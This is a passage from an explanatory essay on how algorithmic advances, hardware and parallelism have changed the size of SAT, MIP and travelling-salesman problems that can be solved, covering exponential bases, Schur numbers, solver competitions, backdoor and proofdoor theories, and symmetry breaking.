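Steady exponential growth in computing therefore gives only linear growth in n. If machines double in speed every two years, a program with base 2 gains five variables per decade, and one with base 1.307 gains about 13. The same is true of buying more machines, so at base 2 every ten extra variables cost a thousand times as much as the previous ten.

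A better algorithm can help more than a faster computer because it can lower the base of the exponential running time. With the same machine and the same running time, lowering the base from c₁ to c₂ multiplies the solvable size by ln c₁ / ln c₂. Lowering it from 2 to 1.307 multiplies the size by 2.6, so with a budget of 10¹² steps, the limit rises from 40 variables to 103.

The speed-up from such a change grows with the number of variables. At 20 variables, the algorithm with base 1.307 takes about 5,000 times fewer steps than the one with base 2, and at 100 variables about 3 × 10¹⁸ times fewer. This may be one reason the studies of MIP solvers found larger speed-ups on harder models.

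A lower base also makes every later speed-up more valuable. Each doubling of machine speed lets a solver handle one more variable at base 2 and 2.6 more at base 1.307. Fichte and colleagues found a similar effect in their Time Leap Challenge, where the newer SAT solvers gained more from the newer machine. Techniques that only make each step faster, such as watched literals, add a fixed number of variables. To lower the base, a technique has to cut the number of steps by a factor that grows with n.

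The algorithm with the smaller base may take longer per step. If each step of the 1.307 algorithm took a million times as long as a step of the old one, the old one would still be faster on instances of up to 32 variables. On larger instances, the new one would be faster by a factor that grows about 1.5-fold with each added variable.

### Lowering the base for 3-SAT

Trying every assignment gives a base of 2, and branching on a clause lowers it. In any assignment that satisfies the clause (x or y or z), either x is true, or x is false and y is true, or both are false and z is true. These cases fix one, two and three variables, so the time for n variables is roughly the sum of the times for n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3. The time therefore grows by a factor of about 1.84 per variable, the solution of c³ = c² + c + 1. In 1985 Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer refined this kind of branching and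 proved a base of 1.618.

Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm for 3-SAT starts from a random assignment of the n variables, picks a clause that fails, and flips the value of one of its three variables at random. It repeats this up to 3n times, then restarts from a new random assignment. The algorithm works because each flip has a reasonable chance of bringing the assignment closer to any given satisfying assignment. The two must disagree on at least one variable in a failed clause, so each flip reduces the number of disagreements with probability at least one third. A random walk with those odds gets from j disagreements to none with probability about 1 in 2ʲ. A random start disagrees on each variable with probability one half, so averaging over the starts gives a success probability of about (½ + ½ × ½)ⁿ, or (¾)ⁿ. Roughly (4/3)ⁿ attempts are therefore enough.

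A year earlier, Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane had published an algorithm that takes the variables in random order and guesses each value unless a small group of clauses forces it. When a formula has exactly one solution, the clauses force at least 61.4 percent of the variables on average. That leaves at most 0.386n guesses, and 2 to the power 0.386n is 1.307ⁿ.

The table lists the main steps. The last two columns ignore the polynomial factors that such proofs leave out.

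| Year | Algorithm or proof | Base for 3-SAT | Variables within 10¹² steps | Variables gained from a speed-up of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| | trying every assignment | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 1985 | Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618 | 57 | 14 |
| 1997 | Paturi, Pudlák and Zane | 1.588 | 60 | 15 |
| 1998 | Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane | 1.364 | 89 | 22 |
| 1999 | Schöning | 1.334 | 96 | 24 |
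| 2011 | Hertli | 1.308 | 103 | 26 |

To get from 57 variables to 103 with the 1985 method, a user would have needed a machine nearly four billion times as fast.

Progress then almost stopped. In 2011, Timon Hertli improved the analysis of the 1998 algorithm by proving that its performance on formulas with one solution carries over to all 3-SAT formulas. By 2021, Thomas Hansen and colleagues and Dominik Scheder had lowered the base for formulas with one solution from 1.30703 to 1.30697. At 100 variables, that improvement lets the same amount of computing handle about a fiftieth of a variable more. These algorithms rely on random choices and have a small chance of missing a solution. The lowest base proved for an algorithm without random choices was 1.328, by Sixue Liu in 2018.

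The CDCL solvers that win competitions work very differently from all of these algorithms. They have no comparable guarantee, but they are far faster on most instances that people need to solve.

### What the exponential time hypotheses would rule out

Nobody knows how far the base can fall. Around 2000, Russell Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane introduced two hypotheses about it that are now standard assumptions. They concern k-SAT, the version of SAT with at most k literals per clause. An algorithm has rate s if it solves every k-SAT instance in about 2 to the power sn steps, and sₖ is the lowest rate that algorithms can reach or approach. The algorithms above show that s₃ is at most 0.386.

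The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the claim that s₃ is greater than zero. If it is true, the running time of any algorithm that solves all 3-SAT instances must grow exponentially, with a base no smaller than some fixed number above 1. This rules out polynomial-time algorithms, so ETH implies that P and NP differ. It also rules out algorithms whose time grows as 2 to the power √n, which could exist even if P and NP differ. If such an algorithm could handle 10,000 variables, a 1,000-fold speed-up would let it handle about 2,100 more, and the gain would keep increasing with n. Under ETH, the guaranteed gain from a given speed-up has a fixed upper limit.

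That ceiling could be high. ETH is compatible with a base of 1.01. At that base, a 1,000-fold speed-up would add nearly 700 variables, and 10¹² steps would be enough for almost 2,800.

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is the claim that sₖ approaches 1 as k grows, so for every base below 2 there is some clause length at which no algorithm achieves that base. The best proven bases do rise with clause length, from about 1.47 for 4-SAT to 1.57 for 5-SAT and 1.64 for 6-SAT. But that may only reflect the methods people have found so far, and researchers are much less confident of SETH than of ETH.

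Translating SAT into MIP adds no variables, so an algorithm that solved every MIP with n yes-or-no variables in, say, 1.9ⁿ steps would do the same for SAT with clauses of any length, and SETH would be false. If SETH is true, then, no MIP solver can guarantee that adding a variable will less than double the worst-case time, and a 1,000-fold speed-up raises the guaranteed problem size by about ten variables.

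Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane also proved that ETH applies equally when n counts clauses instead of variables. As a result, if a translation from 3-SAT to another problem increases the size only by a constant factor, ETH implies that the other problem needs exponential time too. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match.

Both hypotheses concern worst-case hardness, and many very large practical instances escape this kind of growth entirely.

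### Measured growth on random formulas

Researchers can measure the base directly on random 3-SAT formulas. A generator draws each clause by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability one half. As the number of clauses per variable rises past around 4.27, formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable, and those near this threshold are the hardest for their size. The unsatisfiable ones are a better test because a solver can't settle them with a lucky guess.

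In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that for nearly all unsatisfiable random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. CDCL builds its learned clauses by resolution, so the running time of pure CDCL must grow exponentially on these formulas even if ETH is false.

The measured base is much lower than 1.307. Zongxu Mu and Holger Hoos reported in 2015 that the median running time of leading solvers on random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold grew by about 3 percent per variable. At a base of 1.03, a 1,000-fold speed-up adds about 230 variables, nine times as many as at the proven base of 1.307. The two bases are not directly comparable, because 1.03 describes the median random formula and 1.307 is a guarantee for every formula.

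Even if each added variable increases solving time by only 3 percent, faster computers raise the record slowly. In 1997 Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and David McAllester published a list of challenges for the field, and the first was to prove that a hard random 3-SAT formula with 700 variables is unsatisfiable. Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen did so in 2001 with a solver designed for such formulas. A machine 20 times as fast, the gain Koch and colleagues measured over the next two decades, would take the same program from 700 variables to about 800. Reaching 1,400 would take about a billion times as much computing. That factor is sensitive to the growth rate, and would be about 15 billion at 3.4 percent per variable.

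People can also build formulas much harder than random ones of similar length. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) tested solvers on 100 instances from past SAT competitions, each with at most 600 variables and 1,000 clauses. The selection favoured hard instances, including pigeonhole puzzles (fitting too many objects into too few places) and networks of parity constraints. The solver Glucose failed on 34 percent of the instances, with 24 hours allowed for each. A random formula with 1,000 clauses would have only about 234 variables at the threshold, and a good solver would finish it quickly.

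### One more colour in fifty years

Some questions in combinatorics provide cleaner records of problem size, because only one number in the question increases. In the 1910s Issai Schur studied ways of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to n so that no three numbers in a sum a + b = c all have the same colour, where a and b may be equal. The Schur number S(k) is the largest n for which this is possible with k colours.

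With two colours, the answer is 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. That leaves no colour for 5, which can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5 and can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5. With three colours, the answer is 13, which people can also work out by hand. Solomon Golomb and Leonard Baumert published the answer for four colours, 44, in 1965. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) gave the answer for five colours, 160.

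The SAT formula for this question has one variable for each pair of a number and a colour, which makes 805 variables for the numbers 1 to 161. One group of clauses gives every number a colour, and a much larger group of more than 32,000 forbids any sum a + b = c in which all three numbers have the same colour. A solver can find a valid colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute. Proving that none exists for 161 took the equivalent of just over 14 years on a single processor.

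Ordinary solvers made no progress on the proof, so Heule used cube-and-conquer, a method that combines two kinds of solver. A look-ahead solver first splits the problem into pieces. For each candidate variable, it sets the variable to true and then to false, propagates the consequences, and picks the variable for which both cases simplify the formula most. The fixed values that define a piece are called a "cube". A CDCL solver then works on each piece. Here the first split produced 10.3 million pieces, and further splitting raised the number to 65 billion. With 2,400 copies of the solver running in parallel, the computation took less than three days.

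Splitting a problem can reduce the total solving time even on a single core. As Heule split one piece of the Schur problem into more parts, the total time first rose, then fell well below the time for CDCL alone. It was lowest at around 10,000 parts. Beyond that, the splitting itself took most of the time.

Parallel hardware would not have been enough without a better splitting rule. Heule's early tests suggested the problem would take many decades of CPU time. Look-ahead solvers commonly score a split by counting the clauses it shortens, giving short ones more weight. In this formula, the clauses about sums outnumber the clauses about colours by about 200 to 1 and are shorter, so they dominate the score. Heule's rule weights a clause by how often the opposites of its literals occur in the rest of the formula. This favours the clauses that give each number a colour, which helps because the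 search in a region ends when a number runs out of colours.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has the same form, with squares. It asks whether all the positive whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no triple with a² + b² = c² is all one colour. Ronald Graham had offered 100 dollars for an answer. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. They also found that in every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, so it cannot have either colour.

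| | Pythagorean triples, 2016 | Schur number five, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers to colour | 7,825 | 161 |
| Colours | 2 | 5 |
| Variables | 3,745 after simplification | 805 |
| Computing time for the solution | about 4 CPU years | just over 14 CPU years |
| Waiting time | about 2 days on 800 cores | under 3 days on 1,200 cores |
| Size of the proof | almost 200 terabytes | more than 2 petabytes, compressed |

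The problem with more than four times as many variables took less than a third of the computing time, and it ran on an older cluster. Counting variables is therefore useful only within one family of formulas, where c stays roughly the same.

The splitting rule also mattered a great deal here. Heule and colleagues first estimated that the Pythagorean problem would take 300,000 CPU hours, but after they adjusted the rule's constants by hand, it took 35,000. At the pace of hardware progress that Koch and colleagues measured, the same saving would have taken roughly fourteen years.

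The proofs are so long because they record the search. A valid colouring fits on a page and takes a second to check, but proving that none exists requires an argument for every piece. Heule needed about 36 CPU years to convert the Schur proof into a checkable form and check it with a formally verified program, more than twice the time it took to find the proof.

A speed-up does not extend such records until it is large enough to solve the next case. Fifty-two years of better machines and better methods took Schur numbers from four colours to five. The sixth Schur number is known to be at least 536. For five colours, the solvers reached about 11 trillion conflicts on the numbers 1 to 161, which corresponds to growth by a factor of about 1.2 per number. If that factor also held for six colours, covering the numbers 1 to 537 would take about 10⁴³ conflicts, some 3 × 10³⁰ times as many. Machines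 that double in speed every two years would need two centuries to become that much faster. This is a crude estimate, and an extra colour would probably raise the factor, but it fits Heule's view that the sixth Schur number may be beyond any computational method.

### What more cores buy

Cube-and-conquer uses thousands of cores efficiently because it splits a problem into independent pieces, but the splitting rule has to suit the problem. General-purpose parallel solvers must handle any formula. The 2026 SAT Competition tested them in two tracks alongside the main one. The table gives the winners' results as SAtRes reports them, with the maximum computing per instance in core-seconds (cores multiplied by the time limit).

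| Track | Winner | Cores | Time limit | Core-seconds | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | mallob-quick | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

From the main track to the cloud track, the computing allowed per instance rose 32-fold and the longest wait fell 25-fold, from 83 minutes to a little over three. The number of solved instances rose by 25. Going from 32 cores to 800 added only one instance but also cut the longest wait by a factor of five. The runner-up in the parallel track solved 282 instances, only six more than the best solver on one core.

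These comparisons assume that the tracks used the same instances, which neither SAtRes nor the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* state. But SAtRes calls its solver, Mallob, the most powerful because it solved more inputs than any other, and that makes sense only if the tracks shared a set of inputs. SAtRes was also the only qualified entrant in the cloud track, so the 800-core results come from its solver alone.

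Even if both tracks had used identical instances, comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the extra cores. The parallel track ran on Amazon's machines with 256 GB of memory, eight times the main track's limit. Its published rules also required a satisfying assignment where one existed but no proof for unsatisfiable instances. A variant of Mallob that checked its proofs while running did significantly worse overall.

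The programs also differ, though they share components. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts searching the original formula while other programs, including Kissat and satsuma, simplify it. Each time a simpler version is ready, Mallob gradually moves its cores to that version. Most of the search threads run copies of Kissat with different random seeds, and they share learned clauses. The single-core winner also combined satsuma with Kissat.

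Earlier competitions show much the same pattern, with 400 instances in each year.

| Year | Main track, 5,000 s | Parallel track | Cloud track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 284 | 320 in 5,000 s | 328 in 1,000 s |
| 2024 | 306 | 353 in 5,000 s | 356 in 1,000 s |
| 2025 | 327 | 337 in 1,000 s | not held |

*The Results of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) reports that solvers ran on 64 cores in the parallel track and 1,600 in the cloud track. The cloud winner could use 320 times as many core-seconds as the main-track winner, and it solved 44 more instances, equal to 38 percent of the 116 that the main-track winner left unsolved.

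Such small gains are unsurprising when running time grows exponentially. If 400 instances have sizes spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 variables, and each added variable multiplies running time by 1.307, a 32-fold speed-up raises the largest solvable size by 13 variables. That adds about five solved instances. Speed-ups add more in real benchmark sets because the people who assemble them choose many instances near the limits of current solvers.

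The effective speed-up is also much smaller than the number of cores. *MallobSat* (Schreiber and Sanders, 2024) cites tests of HordeSat, an earlier solver of the same type, in which 2,048 cores gave a median speed-up of only 13. At base 2, a speed-up of 13 adds fewer than four variables, while a perfect speed-up of 2,048 would add 11. The copies waste much of the computing power by repeating each other's work. Schreiber and Sanders doubled HordeSat's mean speed-up by improving how the copies exchange clauses, and at base 2 a doubling adds one variable.

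Many users value a shorter wait more than the extra instances. After the 2024 competition, engineers at Amazon Web Services, which runs the parallel and cloud tracks, recommended cutting the time limits to 1,000 and 200 seconds. According to the results Heule and colleagues presented that year, the engineers had found that a fivefold cut left the outcome mostly unchanged and that the old limits were too long for most applications at Amazon.

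## Why are some very large problems easy?

SAT solvers finish many formulas from chip design that have a million variables. Buss's 2018 lecture, *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, describes instances with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables as almost routine. Yet *satsuma* (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2024) reports that two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and CryptoMiniSat, each failed to finish a 156-variable formula about pigeons and holes in ten minutes. The number of variables matters less than how fast solving time grows as a problem of one kind gets larger.

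### How solving time grows on real circuits

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured this growth on 766 hardware designs. Engineers look for faults in such designs with bounded model checking, which uses a formula containing a copy of the circuit for each of K clock steps. The formula is satisfiable if the circuit can first reach a forbidden state at step K. The researchers raised K from 1 towards 100 and timed CaDiCaL with preprocessing and inprocessing switched off, then repeated the test with a DPLL solver, which has no clause learning.

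| Growth of solving time | CDCL | DPLL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| linear | 333 designs | 169 designs |
| polynomial, faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| exponential | 148 | 236 |
| unclear | 17 | 89 |

When the time to solve a design grows linearly with the number of steps checked, a solver 1,000 times as fast can check about 1,000 times as many steps. When the time grows exponentially, the same speedup adds only a fixed number of steps. Solving time grows linearly for about twice as many designs with clause learning as without it.

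The labels come from fitting curves over at most 100 steps, and a slow exponential can look like a straight line over such a short range. For one design, 6s54, solving time grows exponentially when K is odd and linearly when K is even, and nobody has explained why.

### Backdoors

Williams, Gomes and Selman proposed in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (2003) that a few variables account for most of the difficulty of a practical instance. Their definition uses a sub-solver, a polynomial-time procedure such as unit propagation that either determines whether a formula is satisfiable or gives up. A set of variables is a backdoor if some choice of values for them lets the sub-solver find a satisfying assignment. It is a strong backdoor if the sub-solver reaches an answer for every choice of values.

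Suppose a formula describes a circuit with 20 inputs and 10,000 internal wires. Once the inputs have values, unit propagation determines the value of every wire, so the inputs form a strong backdoor. The formula has 10,020 variables, but a solver can decide it by trying all 2²⁰ (about a million) input patterns.

Williams and colleagues ran a randomised solver on five practical instances and recorded the smallest number of variables it had to set before simplification solved the rest of the problem.

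| Instance | Variables | Backdoor | Ways to set the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| logistics.d | 6,783 | 12 | 4,096 |
| qg_30_1 | 1,235 | 14 | 16,384 |
| qg_35_1 | 1,597 | 15 | 32,768 |
| pipe_01 | 7,736 | 23 | 8.4 million |
| 3bitadd_32 | 8,704 | 53 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |

A small backdoor helps only a solver that can find it. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to pick 12 variables out of 6,783, so blind search would be impractical. Williams and colleagues proved that restarts let a solver search in polynomial time if the backdoor is no larger than roughly the logarithm of the number of variables and the solver's branching rule is good enough at picking backdoor variables. This would help explain why restarts and good branching rules matter so much in practice.

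The measurements are weaker than the theory. All five instances are satisfiable, and the researchers did not measure strong backdoors, which would be needed to explain fast proofs of unsatisfiability. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) notes that industrial instances can have both large and small backdoors. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reviews later studies and concludes that backdoors in industrial instances are often large, and that their size is only weakly related to CDCL running times.

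### Treewidth and communities

Another explanation is that practical formulas have few connections between their parts. In a model-checking formula, step 5 and step 6 share only the variables for the circuit's memory. If the memory has 10 bits, a program can keep a table of the 1,024 possible memory states and update which ones are reachable at each step. The work then grows linearly with the number of steps. Treewidth is roughly the number of variables such a table must cover when the clauses are arranged in the best possible chain or tree. This method takes time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the length of the formula.

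Treewidth does not explain why some very large problems are easy, because many industrial instances have large treewidth and are still easy. It also does not explain the results on the 766 designs. Zhang and colleagues note that the table method would scale linearly on all of them, whereas CaDiCaL's time grows exponentially on 148. They call the treewidth of these formulas small, while Singh and colleagues call the formulas' width large. Both descriptions may be fair, because a circuit with 500 bits of memory would need a table of 2⁵⁰⁰ rows, which is useless in practice, but the table would not grow as K rises.

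Community structure is a looser version of the same idea. Researchers link variables that share a clause, divide the variables into groups, and calculate the modularity, which is high when many more links fall within groups than chance would produce. Industrial formulas have higher modularity than random ones, and several studies found that solvers tend to be faster when modularity is high.

But modularity can't be the cause by itself. If we combine 100 copies of a hard formula, each with its own variables, the copies share no links, so the modularity is at least 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Yet the combined formula is at least as hard as a single copy. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves more generally that SAT remains NP-hard when restricted to formulas with good community structure. Zhang and colleagues found high modularity in both their linear and exponential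 designs. The ratio of clauses to variables, which identifies the hardest random formulas, was also about the same in both groups.

Moshe Vardi and Vijay Ganesh, who both worked on the study of the 766 designs, also wrote a survey of attempts to explain why solvers work so well. Singh and colleagues, including Ganesh, conclude that no earlier measure both describes real instances and guarantees a short proof.

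### Short summaries, and the effect of shuffling

Singh and colleagues propose a replacement, which they call a proofdoor. It divides an unsatisfiable formula into a sequence of chunks, such as the clock steps of a circuit. Each chunk is followed by an interpolant, a set of clauses that follows from all the chunks so far, mentions only variables that appear again later, and contradicts the remaining chunks. If every interpolant is short, every chunk has a simple structure, and each clause in an interpolant depends on few clauses of the previous one, then the formula has a resolution proof of polynomial length.

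The theorem covers some formulas that treewidth does not. For example, chip designers need to verify that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order, and the formula for this has large treewidth but short summaries. However, solvers may not find the short proofs that the theorem guarantees, since finding short resolution proofs is itself NP-hard. Singh and colleagues prove that an idealised CDCL solver, one that always guesses the right variable, can find them for the formulas the theorem covers.

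Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real runs. The strongest possible summaries usually stayed about the same size from step to step on the linear designs, and grew exponentially on most of the exponential ones. The researchers then checked whether CaDiCaL had learned clauses with the same effect as each summary before moving to the next step. Of the 60 linear designs, this held completely for 41 and not for 7, and the check timed out on 12. Of the 28 exponential designs, it held for 3 and failed for 1, and the check timed out on 24. The evidence is therefore good for the easy designs but thin for the hard ones. Computing the summaries is also often harder than solving the formula, so researchers can use proofdoors to explain a result afterwards but seldom to predict one.

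An experiment in the same study counts against every explanation based on the formula's structure alone. The researchers took designs with linear growth, shuffled the order of the clauses and of the literals inside them, and swapped true and false for about one variable in a hundred. These changes preserve the formula's treewidth, communities and backdoors, yet CaDiCaL took 738 percent longer on average. The program that wrote the original formula had listed the clauses in a natural, step-by-step order, and the solver's first choices of variable depend on that order. Industrial instances are therefore easy partly because of how engineers' tools write them down.

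### Pigeons and holes

The pigeonhole formula is a statement that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. It has a variable for each combination of pigeon and hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to be in at least one hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause forbids both from being in that hole. With 12 holes, the formula has 156 variables and 949 clauses.

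Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes is exponentially long in n. CDCL derives its clauses by resolution, so pure CDCL needs exponential time on this problem however well it chooses which variables to branch on. Resolution has no short way to express the counting argument that makes the answer obvious to a person.

Cutting planes, which MIP solvers use, do. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let x, y and z stand for three pigeons in the same hole. The clauses give

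x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1

Adding these and dividing by two gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1. Similar steps add the other pigeons one at a time, until a single inequality limits each hole to one pigeon. Adding these inequalities over all n holes gives at most n pigeons, but adding the clauses for the pigeons gives at least n + 1. The number of steps grows only polynomially with n. Rounding is essential, because without it the linear program has a solution in which every pigeon is spread evenly over all the holes.

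Symmetry gives another short proof. The holes are interchangeable, so any solution stays a solution if two holes swap their contents. If there were a solution with five pigeons and four holes, we could renumber the holes so that pigeon 1 sits in hole 4. Pigeon 2 would then be in one of holes 1 to 3, and we could renumber those to put it in hole 3. In the same way, pigeon 3 could go in hole 2 and pigeon 4 in hole 1, which would leave no hole for pigeon 5. A solver without symmetry breaking may have to refute all 24 ways of numbering the holes, and with 12 holes there are about 479 million.

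In *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) turn this argument into single-literal clauses. For five pigeons and four holes, seven such clauses are enough for unit propagation to reach the contradiction without guessing. One places pigeon 1 in hole 4, and the other six rule out holes for pigeons 1 to 3.

The 2024 tests of Satsuma, which used a more general kind of symmetry-breaking clause, had already shown how much time this saves. The last column below includes the time spent finding the symmetries.

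| Holes | CaDiCaL alone | Satsuma, then CaDiCaL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.04 s | 0.01 s |
| 10 | 30 s | 0.01 s |
| 12 | more than 600 s | 0.01 s |
| 50 | more than 600 s | 0.2 s |
| 100 | more than 600 s | 1.4 s |

Between 7 and 10 holes, CaDiCaL's time grew about ninefold per hole. At that rate, a machine 1,000 times as fast could handle three more holes, and 100 holes would take 10⁸⁷ times as long as 10. This extrapolates from two measurements, but no plausible correction would let faster hardware solve 100 holes. With Satsuma, going from 50 holes to 100 multiplied the time by about seven and the formula's length by eight.

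Each kind of reasoning helps with only one kind of obstacle. In the same tests, CaDiCaL on its own solved 2 of 6 Urquhart formulas within ten minutes. These formulas consist of contradictory parity constraints. CryptoMiniSat solved all six in about a second or less, probably because it can treat parity constraints as equations and eliminate variables from them. Satsuma helped less with graph colouring, where it raised the number of instances CaDiCaL solved from 20 to 28 out of 55.

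### What symmetry breaking adds in competitions

The winners of the main and parallel tracks of the 2026 SAT Competition both used Satsuma. SAtRes reports that the parallel entry, built with two of Satsuma's developers, also ranked first on unsatisfiable instances. Exploiting symmetry should help most on these instances, because on a satisfiable instance a solver can stop at the first satisfying assignment and may never reach symmetric copies of its failed attempts.

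Anders, Codel and Heule ran CaDiCaL with and without their new clauses on 5,344 instances from the competitions of 2002 to 2021. The clauses cut the average time by about 6 percent, from 1,608 seconds to 1,506, including Satsuma's own time. But for 67 of the instances, CaDiCaL found no answer within 5,000 seconds without the clauses and found one in about a second with them. If each timeout counted as 5,000 seconds, those 67 account for about 60 percent of the total time saved. On 137 formulas that researchers had designed to be highly symmetric, the average fell from 3,139 seconds to 1,251.

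An advance that removes exponential running time can look minor in an average, because it mostly affects a few instances and the time limit caps the measured time savings on them.

MIP solvers already handled symmetry routinely, and Anders, Codel and Heule adapted their method from one used in MIP. Yet symmetry breaking had not become mainstream in SAT by late 2025, according to *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025). One obstacle was that solvers had to prove their answers, and except in special cases, nobody knew how to write a symmetry argument in the standard proof format. Older methods also added so many clauses that they slowed solvers down on satisfiable instances. Much of the recent work went into making symmetry breaking faster and its results checkable.

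### From 49 cities to 85,900

Among MIP problems, the travelling-salesman problem has the longest record of growth in the size of the instances solved. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The table lists some of the largest trips that researchers had proved to be the shortest possible.

| Year | Cities | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1954 | 49 | Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson |
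| 1977 | 120 | Grötschel |
| 1980 | 318 | Crowder and Padberg |
| 1987 | 2,392 | Padberg and Rinaldi |
| 1994 | 7,397 | Applegate, Bixby, Chvátal and Cook |
| 1998 | 13,509 | the same four |
| 2004 | 24,978 | the same four and Helsgaun |
| 2006 | 85,900 | the same five, Espinoza and Goycoolea |

Nobody seems to have found a provably shortest tour for a longer list of stops since, though in 2025 Cook and three colleagues came close with a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea.

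Faster machines can't explain this growth. Researchers added 85,851 cities between 1954 and 2006. If each extra city had doubled the running time, computers that doubled in speed every two years would have accounted for only 26 of them.

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved the 49-city problem by tightening the linear program. The model has a yes-or-no variable for each pair of cities, which is 1 if the trip goes directly between them. Every city must have exactly two of these links. That alone allows a "trip" made of several separate loops, so they added a rule that at least two links must connect any group of cities to the rest. Forty-nine cities have more than 500 trillion groups, but only a few of these rules matter. So they solved the linear program, looked for a group that broke the rule, added the rule for that group and solved again.

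On typical maps, the bound from these rules is within about 1 percent of the shortest trip's length, and later families of cuts close most of the remaining gap. When the bound is that close to the length of the best known trip, a branch that forces even a small detour has a bound above that length, so the solver can discard the whole branch.

Loose bounds make small instances hard. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong arranged cities so that the bound from the group rules falls towards three quarters of the length of the shortest route as the number of cities grows. That is the worst ratio anyone has found, and many researchers suspect it is the worst possible. Concorde, the program that set the later records, took several days to solve one of their instances with 200 cities, more than a million times as long as it takes for an ordinary instance of similar size.

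### Good answers arrive before proofs

Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program found the shortest trip through the 24,978 towns of Sweden in March 2003. Proving that no shorter trip exists took until May 2004 and used about 85 years of processor time. Nobody has proved which trip is shortest on a map of 1,904,711 places around the world, but Helsgaun's best is less than 0.05 percent longer than a proven lower bound, so any shorter trip would be only slightly shorter.

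Ordinary MIP models behave similarly. On the MIPfeas benchmark, Nvidia's solver cuOpt scored about as well as a program that finds nothing for the first few seconds and then finds the best known plan. But within ten minutes it proved optimality for only 86 of the 233 models.

A solver can find a good plan by searching one promising region, but to prove that plan optimal it has to rule out a better one everywhere else. A delivery company can therefore usefully solve larger problems than the largest ones solved to proven optimality. How much larger depends on whether the company needs any guarantee, because without a bound it can't tell whether its plan is 0.05 percent or 20 percent worse than the best.

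### People write models that solvers can handle

At a 2009 workshop, Edmund Clarke, who won a Turing Award for work on model checking, and others claimed that solvers easily handled all the SAT instances that arise naturally in practice, according to the blog post *SAT Solvers* (2009). The 148 designs with exponential growth don't fit that claim well, at least at large depths. But an engineer who finds that a design takes too long to check at 60 steps may check only 40, and then the 60-step formula never enters anyone's collection.

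Koch and colleagues describe the same effect in MIP. Modellers work within what current solvers can do, so test collections contain too few models of the kinds that solvers can't yet handle. If a solver never finishes a timetable with five-minute slots, for example, the planner may switch to half-hour slots, which cuts the number of variables to a sixth. Koch and colleagues also point to several old models that still can't be solved in reasonable time unless someone reformulates them or writes a special program. A better formulation keeps the same answer but makes the solver's search much shorter.

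The collections are also biased in the other direction. They leave out many easy models because people seldom donate one that solved quickly on the first try. Koch and colleagues don't estimate the size of either bias.

When a solver improves, its users add products, time steps or clock cycles until it slows down again. Today's million-variable formulas therefore reflect both better algorithms and what people found worth attempting. Fixed series such as pigeonhole formulas and Schur numbers avoid this selection, because nobody can replace the next case with an easier one.

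## How much progress has research effort bought?

Estimating how much research effort speeds up solvers requires measuring the effort as well as the speedup, and Katja Grace had almost no data on effort in 2013. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measured it by counting the people who published papers. On their central estimates, doubling research effort eventually makes SAT solvers about twelve times as fast and LP solvers about twice as fast. Both figures are shaky, and the one for SAT is probably too high.

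### The Jones law of motion

The estimates rest on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. If A is efficiency and E is research effort, then

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, which for a solver means speed on a fixed set of instances. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles annual progress, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly progress gets harder as efficiency rises. With β = 0.5, a solver that has become four times as efficient improves at half its earlier rate for the same effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

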